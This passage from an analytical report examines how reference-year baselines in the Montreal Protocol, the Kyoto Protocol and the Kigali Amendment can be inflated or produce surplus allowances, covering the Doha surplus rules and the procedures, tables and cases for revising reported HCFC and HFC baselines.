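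There are also other possible explanations for the US producers' restraint. Auffhammer and colleagues suggest that firms such as DuPont held back because they were ahead in developing substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable for DuPont, which hoped that international rules would open more profitable markets. A company has reason to let a failing product decline regardless of what it expects from a baseline. The lead in substitutes may have been small, since Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the treaty's restrictions led to a substantial increase in research on alternatives.

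Treating several countries as one player also obscures who gained. Auffhammer and colleagues argue that this treatment is justified because the Community negotiated jointly and Japan followed its lead. UNEP's report on the April session shows that the Community did insist that the treaty treat it as a single unit. But joint negotiation does not mean that governments ran their factories jointly. A company in one member state would still have paid for its own extra output while others shared the larger total.

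The study also cannot distinguish real output from invented output. It says that European producers had an incentive to push production beyond profitable levels, "in actuality or on paper", and that only plant or company data could separate the two. The distinction matters because choosing a reference year that has already ended prevents extra production but not false returns. The study used data from an industry survey, whereas governments filed the 1986 returns. If a ministry had inflated its return and the companies had answered the survey honestly, the study would have missed it.

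It remains plausible that some CFC producers raised their output for the treaty, given the incentive and the upturn in production. But the evidence does not establish that they did, so 200,000 tonnes is not a reliable measure of how much a coming agreement inflates output.

### Countries that cut before the treaty

Later work on CFCs is indirectly relevant because some countries appeared to reduce their use before the treaty obliged them to. Economists noticed that richer countries had cut more in the late 1980s, almost in proportion to national income, and inferred that the first limits required little more than governments would have done anyway. If so, few countries would have had much reason to inflate a baseline, since they would not have needed the extra allowance.

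Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that the emission figures behind this result were largely imputed and overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. When he repeated the analysis with the reported figures, the proportional relationship disappeared. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended the older data, arguing that it was the only information governments could respond to at the time. That defence suits a study of what governments believed, but Wagner's objection matters more for checking baselines because it concerns what countries emitted. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the path of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and also concluded that the treaty had a real effect, which means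 countries had a motive to inflate their baselines after all.

However, neither side of this dispute tests for baseline inflation. Cuts after 1986 do not rule out an inflated 1986 figure, which would make those cuts look larger.

### Past years

If the reference year is already over, a country can't raise its output to inflate its baseline, but its government can still overstate the figures it reports. Each country had to send UNEP its 1986 data on CFCs and halons within three months of joining the treaty, which accepted "best possible estimates" where a country had no records. By then the country knew exactly how much each reported tonne would add to its allowance. Countries that join late are in the same position with HFCs. In 2026 UNEP listed six that had recently ratified the Kigali Amendment and had not yet reported their HFC baseline data. If their reference years are 2020 to 2022,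 as for most developing countries, their officials will be compiling figures for imports that arrived four to six years earlier.

An old reference year can also go out of date, as 1990 did for Russia under the Kyoto Protocol. The Montreal Protocol addressed one form of this problem by letting a developed country add the output of CFC plants that were not yet running in 1986 to its production figure for that year. The plants had to be under construction or contract before 16 September 1987, the day of signature, and provided for in national legislation before 1 January 1987. The country had to finish them by the end of 1990, and the added output could not raise its yearly consumption above 0.5 kilograms per head. Because the legislation had to predate 1987, the year of the final talks, a government could not invent a plant during those talks.

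A past reference year disadvantages countries that acted early. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already given up most aerosol uses by 1986, so their baselines lacked tonnes that other countries' baselines still included. A 1977 reference year would have credited their efforts, but the records were poorer and the picture of the industry would have been ten years old. Auffhammer and colleagues similarly warn, based on their results, that countries that do not build up their output beforehand will probably have to make larger relative cuts.

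### Future years

The argument for a future reference year is that governments can organise the counting before it begins. The Kigali Amendment required every party to license its HFC imports and exports from 1 January 2019 or, if it joined later, within three months of the amendment taking effect for it. That date was a year before 2020, the first reference year for developing countries. But a developing country that was not ready could wait until 1 January 2021, so it might have had no licensing records for 2020. The faulty figures from Belize and Mali show that data from a reference period announced years ahead can still be badly wrong.

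Negotiators also cannot know whether the years they choose will be typical. When they settled on 2020 to 2022, they could not foresee that the COVID-19 pandemic would disrupt trade for part of that period. A country whose imports collapsed in 2020 gets a baseline too low for its ordinary needs, and so has a legitimate reason to ask for a higher one.

Choosing a future year gives parties an incentive to produce or import more during that year, and firms that expect a national quota to be divided by past output have their own incentive to do the same. How much extra allowance this yields depends on the limits that follow. For a developed country, an extra tonne of CFC consumption in 1986 yielded only about five tonnes of allowance in total. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required only a freeze and then a cut to half of the 1986 level, which would have let a party that inflated its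 1986 figure keep half of the extra tonnes indefinitely. But the parties later agreed to phase CFCs out altogether, and the limit reached zero in 1996. If the parties can tighten the percentages later, a party that inflates its baseline cannot be sure how long the extra allowance will last.

### Averages and ceilings

Averaging the baseline over several years makes it more expensive to inflate through real purchases. In the last section's example, an importer had to buy three extra tonnes over 2020 to 2022 to raise its baseline by one tonne. At the hypothetical prices used there, it broke even if a tonne of allowance was worth about $310. With 2022 alone as the reference period, it would have needed only one extra tonne and broken even at about $98. Averaging adds less to the expense of false reporting, because inventing a tonne costs little even when repeated each year. But a ministry would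 have to falsify three returns and keep them consistent. If an audit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing each one, independently of the others, the chance of exposing at least one is 27 per cent.

An average also dilutes an unusual year or a single mistake without removing it. It doesn't help when the whole period is unusual, or when a party has inflated its figures for every year. The median of three years would exclude one bad figure, whatever its size, although a party that inflated two of the three would still shift it. None of the baselines in the table uses a median.

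For CFCs in developing countries, the treaty also capped the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, the same threshold that decided which countries qualified for the ten-year delay. Importers cannot raise the cap because it depends on population, but it does not stop a country far below it from reporting 800 tonnes when it uses 500.

Negotiators who expect long talks can also reduce the opportunity to inflate baselines simply by choosing a reference year that has already ended at the first meeting and saying that they will not change it. The CFC talks began in December 1986, and delegates could have chosen 1985 then. Because they left the question open until the following spring, producers had reason to keep their output up while the talks went on.

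## Choosing the formula: how accurate figures can still give surplus allowances

Allowances calculated from accurate figures for a past year can still far exceed what the holder needs. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia and Ukraine ended up with billions of tonnes of allowances they did not need.

### From 1990 emissions to five years of allowances

Russia and Ukraine each had a target of 100 per cent of their 1990 emissions, so they could emit as much every year from 2008 to 2012 as they had in 1990. Their emissions peaked in the late 1980s, then fell steeply as central planning collapsed. Kollmuss (2013) points out in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* that emissions in both countries were already well below the 1990 level when negotiators fixed the targets.

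den Elzen, Roelfsema and Slingerland (2009), in *Too hot to handle?*, a report for the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, worked out what this meant for Russia. In billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

Allowance = 3.48 a year × 100% × 5 years = 17.4

Expected emissions = 2.04 a year × 5 years = 10.2

Surplus = 17.4 − 10.2 = 7.2

Russia could have increased its emissions by 70 per cent and still complied. The surplus of 7.2 billion is probably too high, because the 1990 figure came from the agency's own model. The United Nations inventory puts Russia's 1990 emissions at 3.33 billion tonnes, which would reduce the surplus to 6.4 billion.

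Some countries gained more by choosing their base year. Transition economies were allowed to do this, and Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania picked years before 1990, when their emissions were 15 to 17 per cent higher than in 1990. A country that emitted 116 million tonnes in its chosen year and 100 million in 1990 could accept an 8 per cent cut and still receive allowances for about 107 million tonnes a year. Den Elzen and colleagues' figures for the newer, central European members of the European Union imply that the earlier base years added about 0.8 billion tonnes to their allowances, roughly 30 per cent of their surplus.

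The surplus came from the terms countries negotiated, not from false reports. Russia officially reported 648 million tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels for 1990, and Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, calculated 650 million from International Energy Agency data. Ukraine had not yet filed an official estimate, but review teams later checked the reports of every country with a target.

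### How large was the surplus?

Victor and colleagues estimated the combined surplus of Russia and Ukraine under six scenarios of future energy use. In the scenario that expert reviewers thought most likely, the surplus was about 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (1,117 million tonnes of carbon). With fast growth and heavy use of coal, it was only 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. There was a surplus in all six scenarios, but in 2001 nobody could be sure whether it would be huge or trivial.

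Later figures were much higher. Korppoo and Spencer's *The Dead Souls* (2009) quoted a World Bank range. Kollmuss used an estimate by the carbon-market analysis firm Point Carbon. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets?* (2019) counted the units remaining in national registries, the electronic accounts where countries hold them.

| Figure, in billions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent | All countries | Russia | Ukraine |
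|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues, 2001, most likely scenario, CO2 from fossil fuels only | not estimated | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| World Bank, 2009 | 7–10 | 3.5–5 | not given |
| den Elzen and colleagues, 2009 | 13 | 7.2 | 3.1, with Belarus |
| Point Carbon, 2012 | over 13 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Carbon Market Watch, 2019, units still held | 14.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

The 2001 estimate is low for two reasons. It left out methane and other gases, which made up about a fifth of Russia's emissions in 1990, and it used a forecast that Russian emissions would be 27 per cent below the 1990 level. A 27 per cent fall across all gases gives a Russian surplus of 4.5 billion tonnes, while Point Carbon's figure of 5.8 billion tonnes implies a fall of about 35 per cent.

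The two estimates of 13 billion tonnes agree partly by coincidence. den Elzen and colleagues put Russia's surplus 1.4 billion tonnes higher than Point Carbon did, but they expected the fifteen older EU members to be slightly short of allowances. Point Carbon found that Britain and Germany each had about half a billion tonnes to spare. Some of that came from the recession and some may have come from climate policy, so not all of it is surplus in the strict sense.

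The registry count seems to include allowances that Ukraine needed to cover its own emissions. Ukraine received about 4.6 billion units and still held 4.0 billion in 2019. At its average rate for 2008 to 2010, it would have emitted about 2 billion tonnes over the five years, leaving a surplus of 2.6 billion units, which matches Point Carbon's estimate. Ukraine had therefore apparently not handed in about 1.4 billion units that it owed. Subtracting these brings the registry total to about 12.7 billion, so 13 billion is a reasonable figure for the unused allowances of all countries.

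### Empty allowances or fair compensation?

Critics objected that the surplus would let buyers emit more without any cut by the sellers. Den Elzen and colleagues estimated that if countries could save and trade all their surplus after 2012, industrialised countries' emissions in 2020 would be 13 per cent below 1990 levels, compared with 21 per cent if the surplus were cancelled. The carbon price would be $5 a tonne instead of $24.

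Russia regarded the surplus as an asset it had gained through an economic collapse. At United Nations talks in Bonn in June 2009, the head of its delegation said that the fall in its emissions had "to a significant extent compensated for the growth of greenhouse gases" in other countries. Korppoo and Spencer answered that any such benefit would vanish if other countries used the allowances to emit more. That objection seems right, because Russia could not consistently claim credit for tonnes it had not emitted while selling others the right to emit them.

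One compromise was the green investment scheme, in which the seller spends the proceeds on cutting emissions. Russia helped design the idea in 2001, but the Protocol never required it. Aldrich and Koerner found that Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania sold allowances before they finished setting up such schemes. Hungary announced that it might use the money for its budget crisis, then changed its mind.

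The better argument for the surplus is that it gave Russia and Ukraine a reason to join. Once the United States had refused to ratify, the Protocol could not take effect without Russia. Tighter targets for the two countries would have achieved nothing if they had caused the treaty to fail. On this view, the incentive took the form of allowances because no government had to find the cash.

It is uncertain how much the choice of 1990 contributed to Russia's decision to ratify. Aldrich and Koerner attribute ratification to it, while den Elzen and colleagues write that ratification took a deal in which the European Union supported Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Russia also made little effort to sell its surplus. Victor and colleagues had valued the Russian and Ukrainian surplus at $22 billion to $170 billion, but Russia had sold none of its allowances when Aldrich and Koerner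 wrote in 2012. Korppoo and Spencer suggest this was because Russia had plenty of oil and gas revenue, buyers feared for their reputation, Russian law made it difficult to transfer state assets, and Moscow resented what it saw as broken promises after ratification.

Even if a surplus was needed to get countries to join, it could have been much smaller. In the model of den Elzen and colleagues, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would together earn about $11 billion in 2020 if they could sell every surplus allowance, and about $12 billion if other countries cancelled them all, because the higher carbon price would make the three countries' forest and project credits worth more. They would earn the most, $19 billion, if they gave up the old surplus and sold only the new allowances from their lenient targets for 2020. The model treats the three countries as a single seller that maximises its revenue,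 which the agency admits Russia had not done. Still, a party that wants money gains little from an allowance so large that selling it sharply lowers the price.

Countries that join in return for surplus allowances may also not stay. Victor and colleagues expected Russia and Ukraine to sell their surplus quickly and leave when it ran out. They thought the countries would sell quickly because officials know they will lose whatever they haven't spent when the next budget is set. Russia instead kept its allowances, took no target for the period after 2012, and was then barred from selling them.

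### The Doha rules

At a conference in Doha in December 2012, the parties agreed targets for a second period, 2013 to 2020, and had to decide what to do with the surplus from the first. Poland had delayed a common European position for three years, and the European Union agreed on one only in the second week of the conference. The parties then adopted a very similar compromise.

Countries with a second-period target could keep all their old allowances in a separate reserve, but could use them only if their emissions exceeded their new allowance. They could also buy from another country's reserve, up to 2 per cent of what the buyer had received for the first period. Countries without a second-period target, such as Russia, could not sell to those that had one. Australia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and others declared that they would not buy old allowances.

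Another rule, Article 3.7 ter, dealt with new surpluses by capping each country's allowance for the eight years at eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008 to 2010 and cancelling anything above that. Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 and promised to keep to 80 per cent of that.

- Its target gives it 1,200 tonnes a year, or 9,600 for the eight years.
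- It emitted 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008 to 2010, so the rule leaves it 8,000 and cancels 1,600.
- If it then emits 1,100 tonnes a year, 8,800 in all, it is 800 short. It cannot use its reserve, because its emissions are still below 9,600, and it has to buy the 800 from other countries.

If the country had promised to keep to 1,000 tonnes a year, its allowance would have been 8,000 from the start, and it could have covered the missing 800 from its reserve. The rules therefore rewarded a country with old surplus for accepting a target close to its recent emissions.

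Ukraine, for example, had a target that gave it about 706 million tonnes a year, but it had emitted 390 million a year in 2008 to 2010. The rule would have cancelled 2.5 billion units and left it 417 million units short of covering its projected emissions. With a lower target, its reserve of 2.6 billion units would have covered that shortfall six times over. Ukraine rejected any limit on what it called "this legitimately acquired sovereign property" and, like Belarus and Kazakhstan, indicated that it might not ratify.

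Kollmuss reported that the rule would cancel 3.6 billion units across all the countries with second-period targets and turn an expected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. But the European Union applied the rule to its members jointly, which cancelled nothing. Applying it to each member separately would have cancelled over 2.7 billion units.

Nobody could raise emissions to gain from this rule, because 2008 to 2010 had ended two years before the parties adopted it. Repeating the rule would be riskier, because governments that expected every new allowance to depend on the first three years of the previous period would have a reason to put off cuts until the fourth year.

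The Doha rules took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered. They did not cancel the old units or say what would happen to them afterwards. Carbon Market Watch reported in 2019 that most governments and experts thought the units had no use outside the Kyoto Protocol, although Australia planned to count its own surplus towards its target under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. In December 2020 the Australian government said it would not need to use the surplus. When governments settled the Paris Agreement's trading rules in Glasgow in 2021, they let countries use some Clean Development Mechanism credits towards their first targets but did not provide for the use of assigned amount units. The 13 billion tonnes of old units have, in practice, been worthless since then.

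The problem persisted under the Paris Agreement, which has no common base year or formula and lets each country set its own target. Carbon Market Watch cites estimates that between 50 and 73 countries had set targets above the emissions they could expect without new policy. The estimated excess for 2021 to 2030 was 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes, and Russia again had the largest share, about a fifth.

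### The HCFC component in the HFC baseline

The Kigali Amendment's formula for HFCs creates surpluses in another way, through the HCFC part that it adds. For most developing countries, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent:

HFC baseline = average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 + 65% of the HCFC baseline

Under the Kigali Amendment, developing countries' HFC baselines include 65 per cent of their HCFC baselines. UNEP explains this addition as room for growth, since HFCs will replace some HCFCs as countries phase them out. The HCFC timetable also allowed developing countries 65 per cent of their HCFC baselines from 2020, and according to Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement*, the negotiators assumed that countries would still be using about that much. Most developed countries add only 15 per cent.

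Many developing countries had cut HCFCs much faster than the timetable required, with money from the Multilateral Fund, and some had stopped using them altogether. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found that developing countries used on average 41 per cent of their HCFC baseline in 2020 to 2022 (EIA, 2025). That average is rough because fewer countries had reported for 2021 and 2022 than for 2020, and the missing ones included very large consumers. But the latest figures for all 147 countries come to about 36 per cent, so missing reports do not explain the gap between consumption and the timetable.

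Even when countries report accurately, one that replaced its HCFCs with HFCs before 2020 benefits twice, because the new HFCs count in its 2020–2022 average and it still gets the 65 per cent. One that went straight to other refrigerants, such as hydrocarbons or ammonia, gets an allowance for HFCs it never needed.

Botswana's HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 averaged the equivalent of 154,645 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The HCFC part of the formula adds 235,347 tonnes, which brings its baseline to 389,992 tonnes. The added amount is 65 per cent of Botswana's HCFC baseline, which must therefore be about 362,000 tonnes. If the formula had used the 41 per cent average instead of 65 per cent, Botswana's HFC baseline would be about 303,000 tonnes, 22 per cent lower.

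EIA collected the figures for eleven countries that had applied for phase-down funding in 2025. Eight of them, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, are:

| Country | HFC baseline | Share from HCFC part | Average HFC use, 2020–2022 | HFC use, 2024 | 2024 use as share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 390 | 60% | 155 | 390 | 100% |
| Mongolia | 57 | 49% | 29 | 56 | 97% |
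| South Africa | 13,843 | 37% | 8,678 | 10,049 | 73% |
| Ethiopia | 347 | 34% | 229 | 200 | 58% |
| Tanzania | 219 | 17% | 182 | 143 | 66% |
| Eritrea | 169 | 14% | 146 | 169 | 100% |
| Angola | 3,878 | 9% | 3,537 | 3,878 | 100% |
| Serbia | 3,262 | 6% | 3,082 | 2,900 | 89% |

Ethiopia and Tanzania consumed less in 2024 than in the reference period, and their consumption could grow by more than half before reaching their limits. South Africa's consumption grew by 16 per cent but was still less than three-quarters of its baseline. Without the HCFC part of the baseline, South Africa, Botswana, Mongolia, Eritrea and Angola would have exceeded their limits.

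The figures for Botswana, Eritrea and Angola are suspiciously close to the limit. Angola reported 3,877,981 tonnes against a baseline of 3,878,000, and Eritrea was 13 tonnes below its own. This could happen if a government issued import licences up to the limit and importers used them all, or if a ministry adjusted its return to fit. Import records could show which happened. If the reported consumption was real, the countries soon used their surplus allowances, and Botswana's importers brought in two and a half times as much as in the reference period.

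China, the largest consumer of HFCs, also has headroom. Its consumption in 2023 was 769.4 million tonnes, or 85 per cent of its baseline, according to EIA's *China’s emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, so it could grow by about 18 per cent before reaching the limit. But the formula did not give every country a surplus. Of 122 countries with data, 14 reported consumption above their baseline in the latest year, and 11 of those were at least 25 per cent above it.

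UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing, calls it a significant achievement that developing countries' HFC consumption peaked in 2022 and then fell, before any limit applied to them. For most of these countries, 2022 was also the last year of the reference period for their baselines. Baseline inflation would make consumption rise until the reference period ended and then drop. Recovery from the pandemic, or importers stocking up before their governments introduced quotas, could produce the same pattern. The totals for all developing countries are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

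Surplus HFC allowances do less damage than surplus Kyoto allowances because a country cannot save unused HFC allowances for later years. The surplus mainly weakens the early limits. According to EIA, 61 of the 73 phase-down plans that the Multilateral Fund had approved by late 2025 allow more HFC consumption in 2029 than the country averaged in 2020 to 2022.

EIA wants the Fund to use countries' actual HCFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 when it estimates what a phase-down plan achieves. Using that consumption in the baseline formula would have reduced the surplus, but it would also have given larger HFC allowances to countries that had been slow to give up HCFCs. For example, two countries might each have an HCFC baseline of 1,000 tonnes and average HFC use of 500 tonnes. If the first still used 65 per cent of its HCFC baseline and the second only 10 per cent, the first would get 1,150 tonnes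 and the second 600. Under the formula the parties adopted, both get 1,150 tonnes. Using actual consumption would also have given importers a reason to keep their HCFC purchases high until 2022. The HCFC baseline was already fixed, so extra imports could not raise it.

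## Checking reported figures before they fix an allowance

The formulas in the last section turn reported figures into allowances whether or not the figures are right. Under the Montreal Protocol, no inspector audits a country's reported figures before they become its baseline. The Ozone Secretariat queries figures that look odd, but in practice a baseline stays as first reported until the country asks for a change.

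### How a country changes its baseline

In 2001, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in decision XIII/15 on a procedure for requests to change a baseline. The preamble to the Meeting of the Parties' *Decision XXIX/17*, which lowered the Philippine baseline in 2017, describes the steps. The country applies to the Implementation Committee, which works with the Secretariat and the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund to confirm that the evidence justifies the change. If it does, the Implementation Committee sends a draft decision to the yearly Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

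Since 2003, decision XV/19 has required a country that wants to correct a reported figure to name the year, propose a new figure, and explain how it collected and checked both the old figure and the new one. Its supporting evidence can include the invoices, customs papers, surveys and economic data listed earlier. Economic data cannot prove a figure, but they can show that one is implausible, for example if a country's claimed refrigerant use doubled while its economy shrank.

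The list is a set of suggestions, according to the Ozone Secretariat's text of the decision. The parties recognised that some countries no longer have the original papers. They also accept totals compiled from invoices if copies are available on request. The Committee can ask the agencies that helped to collect the data, such as the World Bank, to comment on the explanation. If it still needs more information, it can propose that the country invite a representative to look for it on the spot, but the visit takes place only if the country agrees to invite one.

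### Twenty-seven revised HCFC baselines

The table lists the HCFC revisions in the Philippine decision and four others by the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol: *Decision XXIII/29* (2011), *Decision XXIV/16* (2012), *Decision XXV/13* (2013) and *Decision XXXIV/16* (2022). All figures are in ODP-tonnes, and a dash means the country did not revise that year's figure.

| Country | Decided | 2009, old → new | 2010, old → new | Change, both years added |
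|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 2011 | 4.5 → 5.1 | – | +0.6 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2011 | 6.0 → 5.8 | – | −0.2 |
| Brunei | 2011 | 4.5 → 5.3 | – | +0.8 |
| Eswatini (then Swaziland) | 2011 | 9.2 → 9.5 | – | +0.3 |
| Guyana | 2011 | 0.9 → 1.1 | – | +0.2 |
| Laos | 2011 | 1.2 → 2.1 | – | +0.9 |
| Lesotho | 2011 | 10.3 → 3.8 | – | −6.5 |
| Palau | 2011 | 0.1 → 0.1 | – | up, by less than 0.1 |
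| Solomon Islands | 2011 | 1.6 → 1.6 | – | up, by less than 0.1 |
| Togo | 2011 | 20.5 → 19.3 | – | −1.2 |
| Tonga | 2011 | 0.0 → 0.1 | – | +0.1 |
| Vanuatu | 2011 | 0.1 → 0.1 | – | up, by less than 0.1 |
| Zimbabwe | 2011 | 12.4 → 17.1 | – | +4.7 |
| Algeria | 2012 | 30.2 → 60.35 | 30.2 → 63.88 | +63.8 |
| Ecuador | 2012 | 20.7 → 25.74 | 14.3 → 21.24 | +12.0 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2012 | 13.9 → 6.22 | – | −7.7 |
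| Eritrea | 2012 | 0.1 → 1.05 | 0.1 → 1.12 | +2.0 |
| Haiti | 2012 | 1.9 → 3.85 | 1.8 → 3.41 | +3.6 |
| Niger | 2012 | 36.3 → 15.95 | – | −20.4 |
| North Macedonia | 2012 | 4 → 2.29 | – | −1.7 |
| Turkey | 2012 | – | 606.0 → 493.03 | −113.0 |
| Congo | 2013 | 7.1 → 9.68 | – | +2.6 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 2013 | 85.7 → 55.82 | – | −29.9 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2013 | 0 → 2.75 | – | +2.8 |
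| Saint Lucia | 2013 | 0.4 → 1.37 | 0 → 0.81 | +1.8 |
| Philippines | 2017 | 194.7 → 162.98 | 222.0 → 160.98 | −92.7 |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 33 → 16.49 | – | −16.5 |

Seventeen countries raised their figures, by a total of 96 ODP-tonnes, and ten lowered theirs, by a total of 290. Because the baseline is the average of the two years, these changes added 48 tonnes to baselines and removed 145. The increases were smaller in total, although more countries made them, because nine of the 17 were under one tonne. Turkey and the Philippines account for 71 per cent of the reductions, and Algeria for two-thirds of the increases. Without those three countries, the reductions still exceed the increases, by 84 tonnes to 32.

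The Ozone Secretariat counted four approved HCFC requests between July 2015 and October 2024, but the table includes only those from the Philippines and Madagascar. The other two could shift the totals if either came from a large consumer.

The corrections are small for the treaty as a whole. If the net reduction of 97 tonnes had applied from 2013, it would have removed about 1,100 ODP-tonnes of allowances by 2039. ICF International had estimated that moving the reference year from 2015 to 2010 would remove 480,000 ODP-tonnes, several hundred times as much.

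For single countries, however, the errors were often large. Nine of the 27 countries at least doubled or halved a year's figure. Tonga went from 0.01 to 2.43 metric tonnes, and Lesotho from 187 to 68. Algeria had reported 497.75 metric tonnes for both 2009 and 2010, which suggests that somebody carried one estimate over to the next year. Its new figures were 1,061.6 and 1,122.5.

The five decisions explain only one of the 27 changes. North Macedonia removed the HCFCs in imported polyols, which are liquids that foam makers buy with the blowing gas already mixed in. The gas had entered the country, but the government no longer counted it as consumption. The other 26 changes could reflect corrected arithmetic, missing importers, a different reading of the rules or the quiet withdrawal of an invented figure.

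### Proving that the gas came in: HFC requests in 2025 and 2026

Countries calculated their HFC baselines from poor records. The standard international customs codes for HFCs became available only on 1 January 2022, so in the first two of the three reference years many customs services could not tell these gases from other chemicals. Morocco adapted its customs system to HFC blends only in February 2023. Nigeria had a licensing system from January 2021, but its customs officers had no codes to enforce it with. Governments found many of the errors in the reported figures when they surveyed their markets to prepare plans for the Multilateral Fund.

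The Secretariat counted 12 HFC requests up to October 2024, of which the parties had approved two. In the other ten cases, the main difficulty was that the country could not formally confirm that the gas had reached its market. When the Committee finds the evidence insufficient in such cases, it asks for more instead of refusing the request, so a request can stay open for years. Nine requests that had failed in October 2024 came before the Committee again in July 2025. It recommended seven for approval, turned Armenia's back again and noted that the Cook Islands had withdrawn.

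The larger requests from 2025 and 2026 are below, in thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The averages come from the yearly figures in the Ozone Secretariat's data reports of August 2025 and August 2026, and leave out the HCFC part of the baseline.

| Country | Average HFC use 2020–2022, first report | Average requested | Change | Committee's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 9,459 | 19,257 | +104% | Recommended approval, July 2025 |
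| Morocco | 1,251 | 2,138 | +71% | Postponed in July 2025, because new data arrived just before the meeting |
| Guinea | 1,343 | 1,654 | +23% | Asked for more evidence, July 2025 |
| Armenia | 326 | 592 | +82% | Still open in August 2026 |
| Mali | 80 | 1,174 | almost 15-fold | Still open in August 2026 |
| Belize | 444 | 105 | −76% | Recommended approval, 2026 |

Nigeria's request was far larger than all the others the Committee accepted in 2025. It would raise the country's full baseline from 15.2 to 25.0 million tonnes. Nigeria consumed 24.0 million tonnes in 2024, 58 per cent above the old limit and 4 per cent below the new one. Its customs data were confidential, so officials first estimated imports from what end users told them. The Committee found this insufficient. Nigeria then collected importers' invoices covering the whole revision, and the Committee accepted them.

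Genuine invoices show that importers bought the gas, but not why they bought it. On the revised figures, Nigeria's consumption rose by 85 per cent between 2020 and 2022 and was slightly lower in 2024. Growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, the range that IGSD gave for much of the world, would explain a rise of 21 to 32 per cent over those two years. Recovery from the pandemic, better record-keeping in the later years, or importers who wanted a larger baseline could account for the rest. The invoices are consistent with all these explanations. They also come from firms that gain from a higher national limit, so export records from the supplying countries would be a stronger check.

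The other six requests that passed came from Pacific island states. Together they would add about 10,000 tonnes to baselines, roughly a thousandth of Nigeria's increase, and the Committee was more lenient with them. In Tuvalu a survey had found four importers who had brought in gas without a licence. According to one passage of the Committee's report, none could produce an invoice, although members spoke of only one missing invoice. One importer had gone out of business. The Committee accepted a letter in which Tuvalu's ozone office expressed confidence in the survey. Guinea, by contrast, had invoices for about 90 per cent of its proposed figure for 2020 and about half of those for 2021 and 2022, but the Committee judged them insufficient. Armenia supplied one invoice for 33 of the 249 tonnes it wanted to add to one year. It said the rest had arrived through a customs union that keeps no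 import records, or through online purchases.

It is reasonable to ask for less proof when a baseline would rise by about 440 tonnes, as in Tuvalu, than when it would rise by 311,000, as in Guinea. But decision XV/19 does not link the proof required to the size of the increase, so a country cannot know beforehand how many invoices will be enough. With a published threshold, importers would know which documents to keep.

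In July 2025 the Committee also closed two ways around the procedure. Some countries had labelled their returns provisional, which let them replace a baseline figure later without justifying the change. Others had filed HFC figures voluntarily before they joined the Kigali Amendment and reported different ones afterwards. The Secretariat will now treat all new baseline returns as official from the start and any later change as a formal request.

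### Baselines that stay too high

Twelve of the 14 HFC requests for which the Secretariat published amounts in 2025 and 2026 would raise the baseline. The exceptions were Belize and the Cook Islands. The Cook Islands had recorded imports of HFC-134a as HFC-143a, a gas that counts for about three times as much. The correction would have lowered its baseline by 675 tonnes, or 12 per cent. The Committee found the evidence insufficient, and the country withdrew the request in May 2025 and kept the larger allowance.

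Two other reductions stalled at about the same time. Côte d'Ivoire told the Secretariat that a data-entry error had inflated its figures for every HFC, and it sent new figures labelled provisional. When it learned that the Committee would have to review them, it withdrew them until a survey was complete. Guinea had agreed to lower its HCFC baseline as part of a plan for the Multilateral Fund, but by July 2025 it had not applied, and the Fund's representative could not tell the Committee why.

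Guinea seems to have followed through since. Its HFC baseline was 1,826,976 tonnes in August 2025 and 1,798,954 a year later. The later figure is what would result if the parties had granted the whole HFC increase of 311,000 tonnes and the HCFC part had shrunk by 339,000 tonnes, or 70 per cent. This is a reconstruction, because the Secretariat's table does not explain the change. If it is right, two large errors had almost cancelled out, and a check of the total alone would have missed both. Guinea's consumption in 2024 was still 2 per cent above its limit.

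When there is not enough evidence for a revision, the first reported figure stands. This blocks unsupported increases, but it also preserves baselines that are too high. A country has little reason to search its archives for proof of a lower figure unless the Fund presses it, because the search costs money and a lower figure would reduce its allowances.

A country can revise its reported consumption more easily than its baseline. If it has exceeded its limit, the parties require only an explanatory note to change that year's figure. Mozambique cut its 2024 figure from 1,184,182 to 652,110 tonnes, half a per cent below its limit. Namibia cut its figure by 35 per cent and Uganda by 62 per cent, and both also ended up below their limits. These corrections may be honest, since the same poor records produced both the baselines and the consumption figures. But if an administrator demands invoices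 for a higher baseline and only a note for lower consumption, countries can still game the limit the easier way, by understating their consumption.

The lack of checking goes back to the treaty's first years. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the Committee's work up to the end of 1995. The Committee had spent most of its time obtaining missing figures, because in 1994 the baseline data of 51 developing countries were overdue. It could get results. When it recommended that Mauritania lose its Article 5 status, and with it access to the Fund, the missing data arrived within days. But Victor found that neither the Secretariat nor any party had formally questioned the accuracy of a figure, and that the Committee had never tried to verify one, although its mandate allowed it to. Many countries had filed estimates,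 which he thought they could presumably manipulate.

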